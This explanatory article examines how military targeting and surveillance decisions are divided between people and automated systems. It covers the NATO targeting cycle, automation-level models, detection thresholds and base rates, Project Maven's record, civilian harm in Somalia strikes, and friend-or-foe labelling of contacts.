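# How people and machines divide military targeting and surveillance decisions

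## The steps of a targeting decision and the ways to divide them

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against, rank the choices, and match a weapon or other means to each one. It includes weeks or months of work in which nobody fires anything, although in everyday speech the word usually means only the last few seconds, when a missile hits a building. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), a study of NATO practice that draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work.

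Machines are involved in most of this work. Sensors detect objects, software sorts and ranks them, other software estimates the damage a bomb will do to its surroundings, and some weapons can find and attack a target without a human operator. Engineers use the term *function allocation* for deciding which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Much of the vocabulary in today's debate about weapons comes from their arguments in the 1950s about how to divide tasks in air traffic control.

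### One truck, from detection to strike

Suppose NATO is at war and there is a truck at the edge of a wood, forty kilometres behind the front line. It may be carrying a rocket launcher or potatoes.

The first decisions about the truck come before anyone has seen it. NATO's targeting cycle has six phases, which in practice overlap and can return to earlier steps. Before phase 1, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or military supplies. In phase 1, the joint force commander, the officer who runs the campaign, turns the Council's guidance into objectives and tasks. If rocket artillery is in none of the approved sets, the truck should never reach a target list, however clearly it shows up on a sensor. People decide what is worth attacking and for what purpose. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and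 AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, thought that serious use of AI at this level was still more an aspiration than a fact.

Then a ground surveillance radar detects something moving. The truck is now a *contact*, an object that a sensor has detected but nobody has fully identified. Signal-processing software mostly determines whether anything is there, because it applies a threshold and shows the operator only the signals that exceed it.

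The next step, *classification*, is assigning the contact to a category, such as a type of vehicle, or friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. An analyst usually does this with software's help, and one sensor is seldom enough. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, expect targeting staff to want imagery before any strike outside remote, empty country. Locating a radio by its signal gets less accurate at long range, and an enemy can transmit false signals to draw fire or waste a drone's time. Suppose a drone goes to look, and its camera shows what seems to be a launcher under netting.

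In Phase 2, target development, analysts work out how the truck fits into the enemy's rocket force and whether losing it would matter. Other staff vet the file, checking that the intelligence is right and that the truck does what the file claims. Validation follows, to establish whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would be lawful, and whether the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and how a force may use weapons) allow it. Validation also covers whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive and what would happen if nobody attacked it. At some point in this phase, the truck must meet the standard for *positive identification*, the degree of certainty that a military's rules demand before its members may treat an object or person as a lawful target. This standard rests on a legal duty to verify. The air, land, sea or special-operations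 component then nominates the truck, and a board reviews the nomination with legal and political advisers present. The commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is not enough intelligence.

In phase 3, specialists work out what kind of weapon, and how many, will produce the effect the commander wants, which they call *weaponeering*. They also estimate collateral damage. Software has done much of the arithmetic for years, including the American programs Capability Analysis Tool, for weapon effects, and DCiDE, for collateral damage. The commander, not the program, uses the estimate to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. In phase 4, the commander gives final approval and the truck is assigned to a unit.

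In phase 5, the unit repeats most of these steps in finer detail, then carries out the mission in a sequence abbreviated as F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The unit finds and fixes the truck again because it can move. A day later, the truck may have left the clearing where it was seen, or it may be beside a school. The aircrew or drone crew and their superiors judge whether the situation still matches what the commander approved. After the strike, in phase 6, analysts assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and their findings feed back into phase 1. They can easily see a burnt-out truck, but the effect on the enemy's rocket force may take weeks to show, and civilian deaths may not be visible from the air.

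Three rules of international humanitarian law apply throughout. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* are the feasible steps attackers must take to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

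Ekelhof uses this example to argue that the debate over autonomous weapons concentrates on phase 5 because that is where the weapon is used. By then, people or software have already done most of the selecting. A rule requiring a person to pull every trigger would not affect the months-long process that put the truck on the list. The argument is weaker for the many targets that do not go through the whole cycle.

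### Planned targets and fleeting ones

Military staffs sort targets by how much warning they have. In *deliberate targeting*, planners identify and locate the target during the planning process, often days or weeks ahead, and handle it as just described. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets of opportunity, which planners knew of but could not locate, or which turned up during other operations or in the last 24 hours. Either kind can include *time-sensitive targets*, which commanders give priority or accept more risk to engage because the time to act is short.

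The staff can wait for the board if the truck returns to the same shed every night, but they may have only minutes if the radar picks it up on a road, heading for a position from which it could fire. They face the same questions either way, but when time is short, different people may answer them, and with less information. The staff have no time for a months-long study of the enemy's rocket force, so they rely on an existing one or go without. Authority also moves down the chain of command. Superiors decide beforehand which decisions a junior officer may take alone, though Tollast and colleagues note that ministers and senior officials keep the final say on some very sensitive targets, however short the time.

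A ship defending itself against an incoming missile has no use for a targeting board. The American Phalanx gun can search for, track and engage such a missile automatically, and similar systems have existed for decades. Ekelhof leaves them out of the analysis because almost no targeting process precedes the shot.

The number of targets has become as pressing a problem as the time available. A counter-terrorism campaign might involve one planned operation every few weeks and a few dynamic ones a day, whereas a large war may involve hundreds of targets a day. According to some reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, more than one a minute. Tollast and colleagues also mention a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, about two a minute.

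Those two figures describe different things. The opening strikes on Iran were fast because analysts had spent decades collecting and combining data. Identifying 3,000 new targets a day would require the analysis itself to be fast. The case for handing judgements to machines is strongest there, but people would also have the least time to check them. Prepared lists also run out. Ekelhof warns that NATO might use up its prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war, partly because studying a country's vulnerabilities in peacetime is politically awkward, and would then have to react to whatever appeared.

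### Dividing the work between people and machines

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, asked to consider the future of air traffic control, listed eleven abilities in which either people or machines do better. They said people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering relevant facts over long periods, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list is also a method for dividing work between people and machines by giving each task to whichever does it better.

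Applied to the truck, the method assigns watching the radar to a machine and recognising a launcher under netting to a person. The second assignment is out of date, since software now routinely recognises patterns in images. Fitts's group had expected such changes and cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. Fitts later dismissed the exercise as trivial and somewhat misleading. Engineers kept using the method, probably because it is short and gives an answer.

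The list treats each task as wholly human or wholly mechanical. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were dealing with remote-controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators share the work with a computer, and they needed something finer. They proposed a scale of *levels of automation*, that is, of how much of a given task the machine does. In the form that later researchers mostly use, it has ten steps:

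1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether to inform the person.
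10. It acts and takes no account of the person.

The two phrases most common in public discussion of military AI describe the middle of this scale. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action, as at level 5. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it, as at level 6. If the operator doesn't respond, because they are distracted or the enemy has jammed the radio link, a level 5 system leaves the truck alone and a level 6 system destroys it.

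A single number for a whole system hides a good deal, however. A drone that fires only on a person's order sounds like a cautious design, until one learns that software chose which of four hundred vehicles the person would look at. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages and setting a level for each one separately. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For the truck they look like this:

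| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An operator steers the drone and watches its video | Software sends the drone to whatever the radar has picked up |
| Analysing it | An analyst compares the picture with known launchers | Software labels the truck a launcher and attaches a probability |
| Choosing | Staff argue over whether to attack, when and with what | Software ranks the truck first and pairs it with a rocket battery |
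| Acting | A crew aims and fires by hand | A missile steers itself to the truck and explodes |

Real systems mix the columns. An ordinary guided missile is highly automated at the last stage but hardly at all at the third, and few people call it an autonomous weapon, because a person picked its target. The British military's planned Digital Targeting Web is a network meant to link sensors with weapons across all the services. It would automate part of the first stage by matching sensors to possible targets, and part of the third by matching weapons to targets.

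In military use, the model is weakest where it separates analysing from choosing. It counts labelling something "hostile" as analysis, but if the rules of engagement let a crew fire on anything hostile, the person or software that applies the label has come close to making the choice.

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found that automating the gathering of information, its analysis and the final action tends to bring more benefit and fewer problems than automating the choice of what to do. One reason is situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Help with gathering information can improve it, but automating the choice weakens it, so a person who must take over from a failing machine has a poorer understanding of the situation.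 The paper was written for laboratories and offices, with genome annotation among its test cases, so the finding may not apply to weapons. It also reports that the 2000 model recommended low to moderate automation of both choosing and acting when the stakes are high. That recommendation is stricter than the general finding and seems the better guide for weapons, because a strike cannot be undone.

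### Why the tasks do not stay put

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the nickname for lists like Fitts's.) They therefore reject an assumption behind all these schemes, that a machine can take over one of a person's tasks and leave the rest of the job as it was. In their view, a table of who does what describes a job that no longer exists once the machine arrives. They think designers should ask how people and machines can get along.

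In the truck example, an analyst before the software might have watched drone video for hours, which was dull but taught the analyst which trucks called at the bakery on Tuesdays. Now software watches the video, and the analyst sees a still image with a box around the truck and the word "launcher". On the chart, the machine has taken over "watch" and the person has kept "judge". But the person now judges with less knowledge than before, and under more time pressure because the software finds more trucks. The person also has to check the machine's label, a new task that the chart doesn't show.

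In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) similarly observed that automating industrial plants may enlarge the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Fitts's group had warned in 1951 that people monitor automatic equipment badly and lose skills they seldom use. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the result. An officer who approves strikes proposed by software is in that position.

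In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels and stages may also fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems of real operating environments. If they are right, a designer cannot use the table above to predict how a targeting cell will perform.

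These criticisms are strong, but anyone building a targeting system still has to decide whether software will label the truck, and "get along together" doesn't answer that. The paper that introduced the four-stage model also states that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Levels and stages are best used to describe an arrangement precisely. Judging whether the arrangement works requires experiments and records of real operations.

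### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Diplomats and lawyers instead divide the machines into two kinds. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person formally makes the decision. An *autonomous weapon system*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not involve AI. Some classifications include landmines, for example.

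Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons, which work only in the execution phase, from decision-support software, which can work across the whole cycle. This software may nominate targets, assess damage, describe a situation, forecast what the enemy will do or recommend a course of action. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a potato truck for a launcher attacks the truck unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

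With decision support, a commander decides whether to attack a particular truck, while with an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand what type of object to attack. They load a profile of a rocket launcher, for example, set an area and a time limit, and launch the weapon, which then applies the profile to whatever it detects. Nobody considers each object individually, and the people who launch the weapon have to judge in advance how it will behave in places and at moments they cannot see.

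The distinction is unclear because it often depends on how a force uses a system rather than on its hardware. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, which makes the system a form of decision support. In auto-fire mode, the same hardware engages targets on its own. Changing the mode therefore changes which legal and diplomatic debate the system falls under. The rules of engagement and the orders of the day can have much the same effect.

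Joining systems together further blurs the line between decision support and autonomous weapons. Tollast and colleagues sketch a chain in which a satellite detects something, a drone investigates, and the drone sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit, all within seconds and without human involvement. None of the parts need be an autonomous weapon, because the satellite carries no weapon, the drone may carry none, and the gun selects nothing. Connected, they select and attack a target without further human action, which is the definition of an autonomous weapon. Adding a soldier who presses a button whenever coordinates arrive formally turns the chain into decision support with a human in the loop. Meaningful human control is a contested standard that requires people to keep enough understanding of, and influence over, the use of force to be responsible for it. It is much more doubtful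 that the chain would meet this standard, because the soldier knows only where the target is.

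## Finding possible targets in surveillance data

The truck at the edge of the wood is one of thousands of vehicles that NATO's sensors may record that day. A person or a machine has to pick it out before anyone can ask whether it carries rockets. People used to do this by watching the footage, and in 2017 American analysts were still counting cars and people on screens and typing the totals into spreadsheets (Allen, 2017). A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's recordings, and nobody looked at most of the rest.

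### From images to a list of detections

To train detection software for video, people draw boxes around objects in many thousands of images and label them, and a training program adjusts a model until its boxes and labels come close to theirs. On new video, the model processes one still at a time, marks regions that resemble the training examples, and scores each by how closely it resembles them. The software discards regions that score below a threshold. Ideally, it also links the remaining boxes from one still to the next, so that a truck filmed for a minute appears as one moving object rather than 1,800 separate ones.

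Radar software does something similar with echoes, comparing each one with the background around it and keeping those that stand out. In a sonar picture of the seabed, a solid object casts a shadow, and software can search for shadows of the right size and shape. Change detection compares a new image with an older one of the same place. It would flag the truck if the clearing was empty in the older image, but would also flag a new haystack. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a think-tank paper that urges faster adoption, lists change detection and the monitoring of objects over time as the two proven functions of computer vision.

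The analyst receives a list of places, times and labels, and checks each entry against the image. Much of the checking depends on information that isn't in the image, such as whether farmers load potatoes in a particular clearing every October. The analyst is also expected to notice objects the system hasn't marked, which is harder. People searching an image tend to stop once they have found something, which psychologists call *satisfaction of search*, and they give up sooner when targets are rare. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* that automatic cues can also make operators stop searching early, because they may assume the system has already found everything.

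### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or machine separates targets from everything else. When software searches surveillance data for launchers, each vehicle has one of four outcomes. A launcher is a *hit* if the software flags it and a *miss* if it doesn't. Any other vehicle is a *false alarm* if the software flags it and a *correct rejection* if it doesn't. The hit rate is the share of launchers that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it flags.

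Launchers score higher than other vehicles on average, but the scores overlap because some launchers sit under netting and some farm trucks carry long pipes. *Sensitivity* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured against the spread of scores within each group. A sharper camera or better training data can increase it. The *threshold* is the score at which the software flags a vehicle. Lowering it catches more launchers but also flags more farm trucks, and leaves sensitivity unchanged.

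The best place for the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Call the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F, and suppose correct answers cost nothing. If p is the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, given its score and how common launchers are, then leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

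p > F / (F + M).

If missing a launcher and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the software should flag only vehicles that are more likely than not to be launchers. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag any vehicle with more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being a launcher.

Before the drone takes off, somebody has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, such as whether it is fifty times as bad. This can't be determined from the images, and keeping the manufacturer's setting is also a decision. The right answer depends on how the list of possible targets will be used. While analysts are only searching, a false alarm wastes perhaps half a minute of one analyst's time. If the same list went straight to a rocket battery, a false alarm could kill a farmer, so the threshold would need to be much higher than the one used for searching.

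The theory also assumes that each classification has a correct answer. That is usually true for a rocket launcher, but it is less clear for a category such as "militant", where membership may depend on whom a man is related to or pays taxes to. Suchman (2022) argues in *Imaginaries of omniscience* that the American military treats the ambiguities of relations on the ground as noise from which it can extract a clear signal. If people disagree about what the category means, better sensors won't settle the dispute, and even the hit rate depends on who labelled the data.

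### Twenty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 vehicles in an area are enemy launchers, and the software detects 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, which would be respectable rates. It would flag 18 launchers and about 200 other vehicles, so only about 8% of the flags the analyst receives would be correct.

The cause is the *base rate*, the share of vehicles that are launchers. There are 499 other vehicles for every launcher, so even a small error rate among them can produce far more false alarms than true detections. Moving the threshold changes the mix of true and false detections. The table keeps the software's sensitivity the same and assumes that both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide.

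| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (98% detected, 10% false alarms) | almost 20 | 0 or 1 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| Middle (90% detected, 2% false alarms) | 18 | 2 | about 200 | 8% |
| High (68% detected, 0.2% false alarms) | about 14 | about 6 | about 20 | 40% |

At the middle setting, the software finds 90% of launchers and classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly, but only 8% of the vehicles it flags are launchers. Advertisers could truthfully cite any of these figures, and a claim of "accuracy" without further explanation could mean any of them.

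A list that is 92% wrong can still be useful, because it reduces the number of vehicles the analyst has to check from 10,000 to 218. Suppose the analyst recognises 90% of the launchers on the list and mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for launchers. About 16 launchers and 10 other vehicles remain, so about 62% of the remaining candidates are real. This optimistically assumes that the analyst's errors are unrelated to the software's. A truck that the software misclassifies as a launcher may well look like one to a person too. The check also can't find the two launchers the software missed, which are among the 9,782 vehicles that nobody is looking at.

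### Cueing tired sonar operators

In the arithmetic, the analyst is a second filter with fixed error rates, but people who work with cues may search differently, and they get tired. Smith and colleagues tested for both effects in American service members trained to find threats on the seabed. Forty-one took part, and the researchers analysed data from the 36 they could confirm had stayed awake throughout.

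The participants scrolled through sonar images of the seabed with target-like objects inserted. Each set of images contained five objects of the main type they were looking for and five of other types, along with clutter such as fish traps and wreckage. In some sessions, an automatic system drew dashed circles around possible targets of the main type. The researchers made the system about as good as those in service, so it missed some targets and raised some false alarms, but they kept the rates secret. Participants accepted or rejected each circle, then marked the object, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

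Everyone did four sessions within about 24 hours, at 7 am, 6 pm, 12:30 am and 7 am again. Half worked without the circles in the first session and the other half in the second, when they were alert. Everyone had the circles in their other three sessions.

Among alert operators, the circles made almost no difference. They found 79.4% of the main targets with circles and 78.7% without, and their false-alarm rates were 82.1% and 80.2%. Those rates are high partly because the researchers counted only objects that operators had actively judged and left out the empty seabed. Sessions averaged 103 minutes with circles and 89 without, although the evidence for a real difference was weak.

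The experiment didn't test why the circles failed to help, but trained operators' main difficulty may have been judging objects rather than finding them. Alert operators rejected about 22% of the correct circles they saw. Without circles, they missed about 21% of the targets. If the system circled most of the targets, as the researchers indicate, then most of the misses that remained with circles were probably objects that operators had looked at and misjudged. A circle shows an operator where to look but gives no reason or probability, so it helps little with the judgement. Operators also accepted about 27% of the wrong circles.

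By the second morning the operators' alertness scores, which the researchers estimated from wristband records, had fallen from above 80 to 58, well below 70, the threshold for impairment. They still found 78% of the targets, and they worked faster. Their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, but their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. Both the increase and the statistical evidence for it are modest. The increase matters because the navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or neutralise an object, and tired operators rated false alarms slightly more like real targets.

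Nobody worked overnight without the circles, so the experiment can't show whether the circles protected the operators from fatigue or had any part in the misplaced confidence. An earlier study by the same group found that operators kept up their performance without any cues, and Smith and colleagues think experience is a more likely explanation for the operators' sustained performance than the circles.

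### Project Maven's drone video

The best-known attempt to automate this kind of search in war is the Pentagon's Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up in April 2017 with a team of six led by a marine colonel, Drew Cukor. Experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where lives weren't at stake and occasional failures would do little harm, and counting things in drone video seemed to qualify. But the journalist Katrina Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her 2026 book, that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI for targeting people and objects, which would mean the low stakes were only temporary.

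People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017. Allen, writing that month, reported strong praise from users in the campaign against Islamic State. Special operators who received the software in Somalia were less impressed, Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model processed each still separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked everything. The analysts found this distracting and quickly stopped using it. According to Kraus (2026), in a review of Manson's book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, the operators disconnected it altogether.

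Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could hide whatever the person was carrying on their shoulder. Eventually, during a live raid, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Kraus adds that Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time. As the launcher example shows, an algorithm can find what analysts miss even if most of its detections are wrong, and a soldier walking towards those bushes would accept many false alarms to be warned of the person hiding there.

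The early errors depended heavily on place. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes algorithms that labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017 and trees as people in Afghanistan a year later. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off caused problems. Long after American forces began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a strip of front 100 kilometres long and 20 deep would yield 20,000 false detections.

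More recent official claims are much more favorable but less informative. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, it lists among its achievements improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, had made the same claim by 2024. The agency's page gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate, terrain or threshold. The claim may well be true, because image recognition has improved enormously since 2017 and the old figures don't show what today's models can do. But an outsider can't compare the two periods, because the early figures are mostly unexplained percentages and the current claim includes no figures.

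*Point, click, destroy* describes a test of the Maven software on video from a drone strike. An analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before the strike. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in under a second. That speed could save lives, but the review doesn't report how often the software mistook other objects, such as rocks, for people. A crew that has seen many false alarms may not stop for a correct one.

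In some places, analysts now do less of the work. Whitworth told reporters in 2025 that the agency labels intelligence products made entirely by machine, so that commanders know no human worked on them (Freedberg, 2025). Whoever receives those products has to do any checking and add any context.

Even a correct detection can contribute to a disaster. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The software could not show who was inside, and the commander had little time to find out. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that a man named Barakat, who was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm and two of his friends were killed. The US military rejected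 his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published in November 2026 with the monitoring group Airwars, also asks whether civilian harm changed after Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date:

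| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. Before Maven there were 0.39 deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

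The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about 9 of 64 before to at least 31 of 153 after, is weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap that wide would still occur by chance roughly one time in four.

Looser rules for strikes were another cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, Africa Command could now attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas before the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. One would expect these changes to increase both the number of strikes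 and the deaths per strike, even without detection software.

The number of strikes has also followed policy in other years. Common Dreams quotes counts of 63 strikes in 2019 and 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency. These come from a different count than Airwars', but the drop is too big to be a result of how strikes were counted, and it happened while Maven was spreading through the American military. Strikes surged again in 2025 after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to launch them (GhanaWeb, 2025).

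Manson writes that after operators in Somalia unplugged the software, it "may as well have been in a closet." For some part of the "after" period, then, the forces had Maven but weren't using it. Nobody has published how long it went unused or which strikes it later assisted.

Maven could still have contributed to some of the extra strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster and looser rules would let forces act on more of those detections. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role. The article's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is sound. The same figures also don't support advocates' claims that AI makes strikes more precise.

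A better comparison would be between March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied without Maven, and the months after the operators reconnected it. That comparison would still cover few strikes and would require the Pentagon's records of which strikes used the software.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' minimum figures for the four years add up to 104, but its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only confirmed or reasonably well-sourced incidents. The before-and-after figures must therefore include some less well-sourced allegations. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007. Part of the gap between the US and Airwars figures may come from who is considered a civilian. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that relaxed targeting standards could lead the military to record dead civilians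 as combatants.

Palantir, which makes the later Maven Smart System that combines many kinds of intelligence for targeting, responded to the November article by calling its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no data on Somalia. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Repeating the analysis for current operations would be even harder. Africa Command has announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

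## Labelling ambiguous contacts as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile

Even if the software and the analyst are right that the truck at the edge of the wood carries a rocket launcher, the analyst still doesn't know whose it is, because opposing armies can own the same kind of launcher. Somebody has to label the contact friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. Labelling a contact on the ground can take days. The crew of a warship or an air-defence battery may have only minutes, since the contact may be flying towards them. The best-documented mistakes come from these ships and batteries.

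### From cues to a label

Air-defence crews rely heavily on *identification friend or foe* (IFF) systems, which send a coded radio signal to an aircraft. A transponder on board answers automatically. A correct answer to an encrypted signal is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of an answer is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either.

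Crews also watch how the contact moves. A steady climb along an airway suggests an airliner, and a fast descent straight towards a ship suggests an attack. They check whether the contact is emitting radar signals of a known type, where it took off, whether a scheduled flight is due, and whether the pilot answers radio warnings. Intelligence reports affect how crews interpret all of this, so a crew expecting an attack that weekend will take an unanswered radio warning more seriously.

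Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give each cue. Suppose one in 21 aircraft approaching a ship is hostile, which makes the odds 1 to 20. If 90% of hostile aircraft fail to answer the transponder signal and 5% of the others do, silence is 18 times as common among hostile aircraft, so it raises the odds to 18 to 20. If hostile aircraft are also four times as likely to fly straight at the ship, a silent contact on that course has odds of 72 to 20, or about a 78% chance of being hostile. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the cues are independent, so if one sailor reports a dive and three others repeat it because he said so, the four reports count as one cue.

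Software can do some or all of the labelling. In 1988 the Aegis system, which runs the radar and missiles of many American warships, tracked aircraft but left the crew to judge what type they were. By contrast, the Patriot air-defence system's computer compares a contact's flight path and transponder response with stored criteria, and displays a symbol for the matching kind of threat.

The label matters because rules of engagement permit different actions for different labels. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a British inquiry summary, reports that the rules in 2003 let Patriot crews fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Once the computer displayed the symbol for such a missile, a crew had most of the justification it needed to fire.

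Rules can also reduce the evidence a crew needs to treat a contact as hostile. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that American commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules, which stressed that they could act on signs of hostile intent and didn't have to wait to be shot at.

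### When "unknown" is the best answer

A crew can leave a contact labelled "unknown" and keep watching, even if the contact has a 78% chance of being hostile. The rule for setting a detection threshold leaves out this option because it weighs only a miss against a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile. Suppose that hitting a non-hostile contact costs 100, letting an enemy through costs 50, and waiting costs 5, on whatever scale the commander uses. The expected costs are:

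- attacking: (1 − p) × 100
- clearing the contact as harmless: p × 50
- waiting: 5

Attacking has a lower expected loss than waiting when (1 − p) × 100 is less than 5, which means p is above 0.95. Clearing has a lower expected loss than waiting when p × 50 is less than 5, which means p is below 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.95, the crew should wait.

If the crew had to choose between attacking and clearing a contact, attacking would have the lower expected loss whenever p, the probability that the contact is hostile, was above two-thirds. They would then attack the contact with a 78% chance of being hostile, despite the 22% chance that it is harmless. When they can also label it "unknown", they do not attack it.

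In general, if F is the loss from hitting a non-hostile contact, M the loss from missing an enemy and W the loss from waiting, attacking is best when the probability that the contact is hostile is above 1 − W/F, and clearing it is best when that probability is below W/M. The range between these thresholds, where the label is "unknown", shrinks as W rises and disappears when W reaches F × M / (F + M), which is about 33 here.

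| Cost of waiting | Clear the contact below | Attack above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 33 or more | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Waiting becomes riskier as an aircraft gets closer, because the ship has less time left to defend itself. The decision on a contact with a 0.85 probability of being hostile (p = 0.85) can therefore change from "wait" to "attack" even though the crew have learned nothing new about it. For the same reason, a contact at p = 0.30 can be cleared even though it might be an enemy.

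Agreeing on how bad each mistake is also matters less when waiting does little harm. If a commander thinks missing an enemy is twice as bad as hitting a harmless contact, and so swaps the 100 and the 50, the attack threshold falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. When the crew can't wait, the same swap halves the threshold, from two-thirds to one-third.

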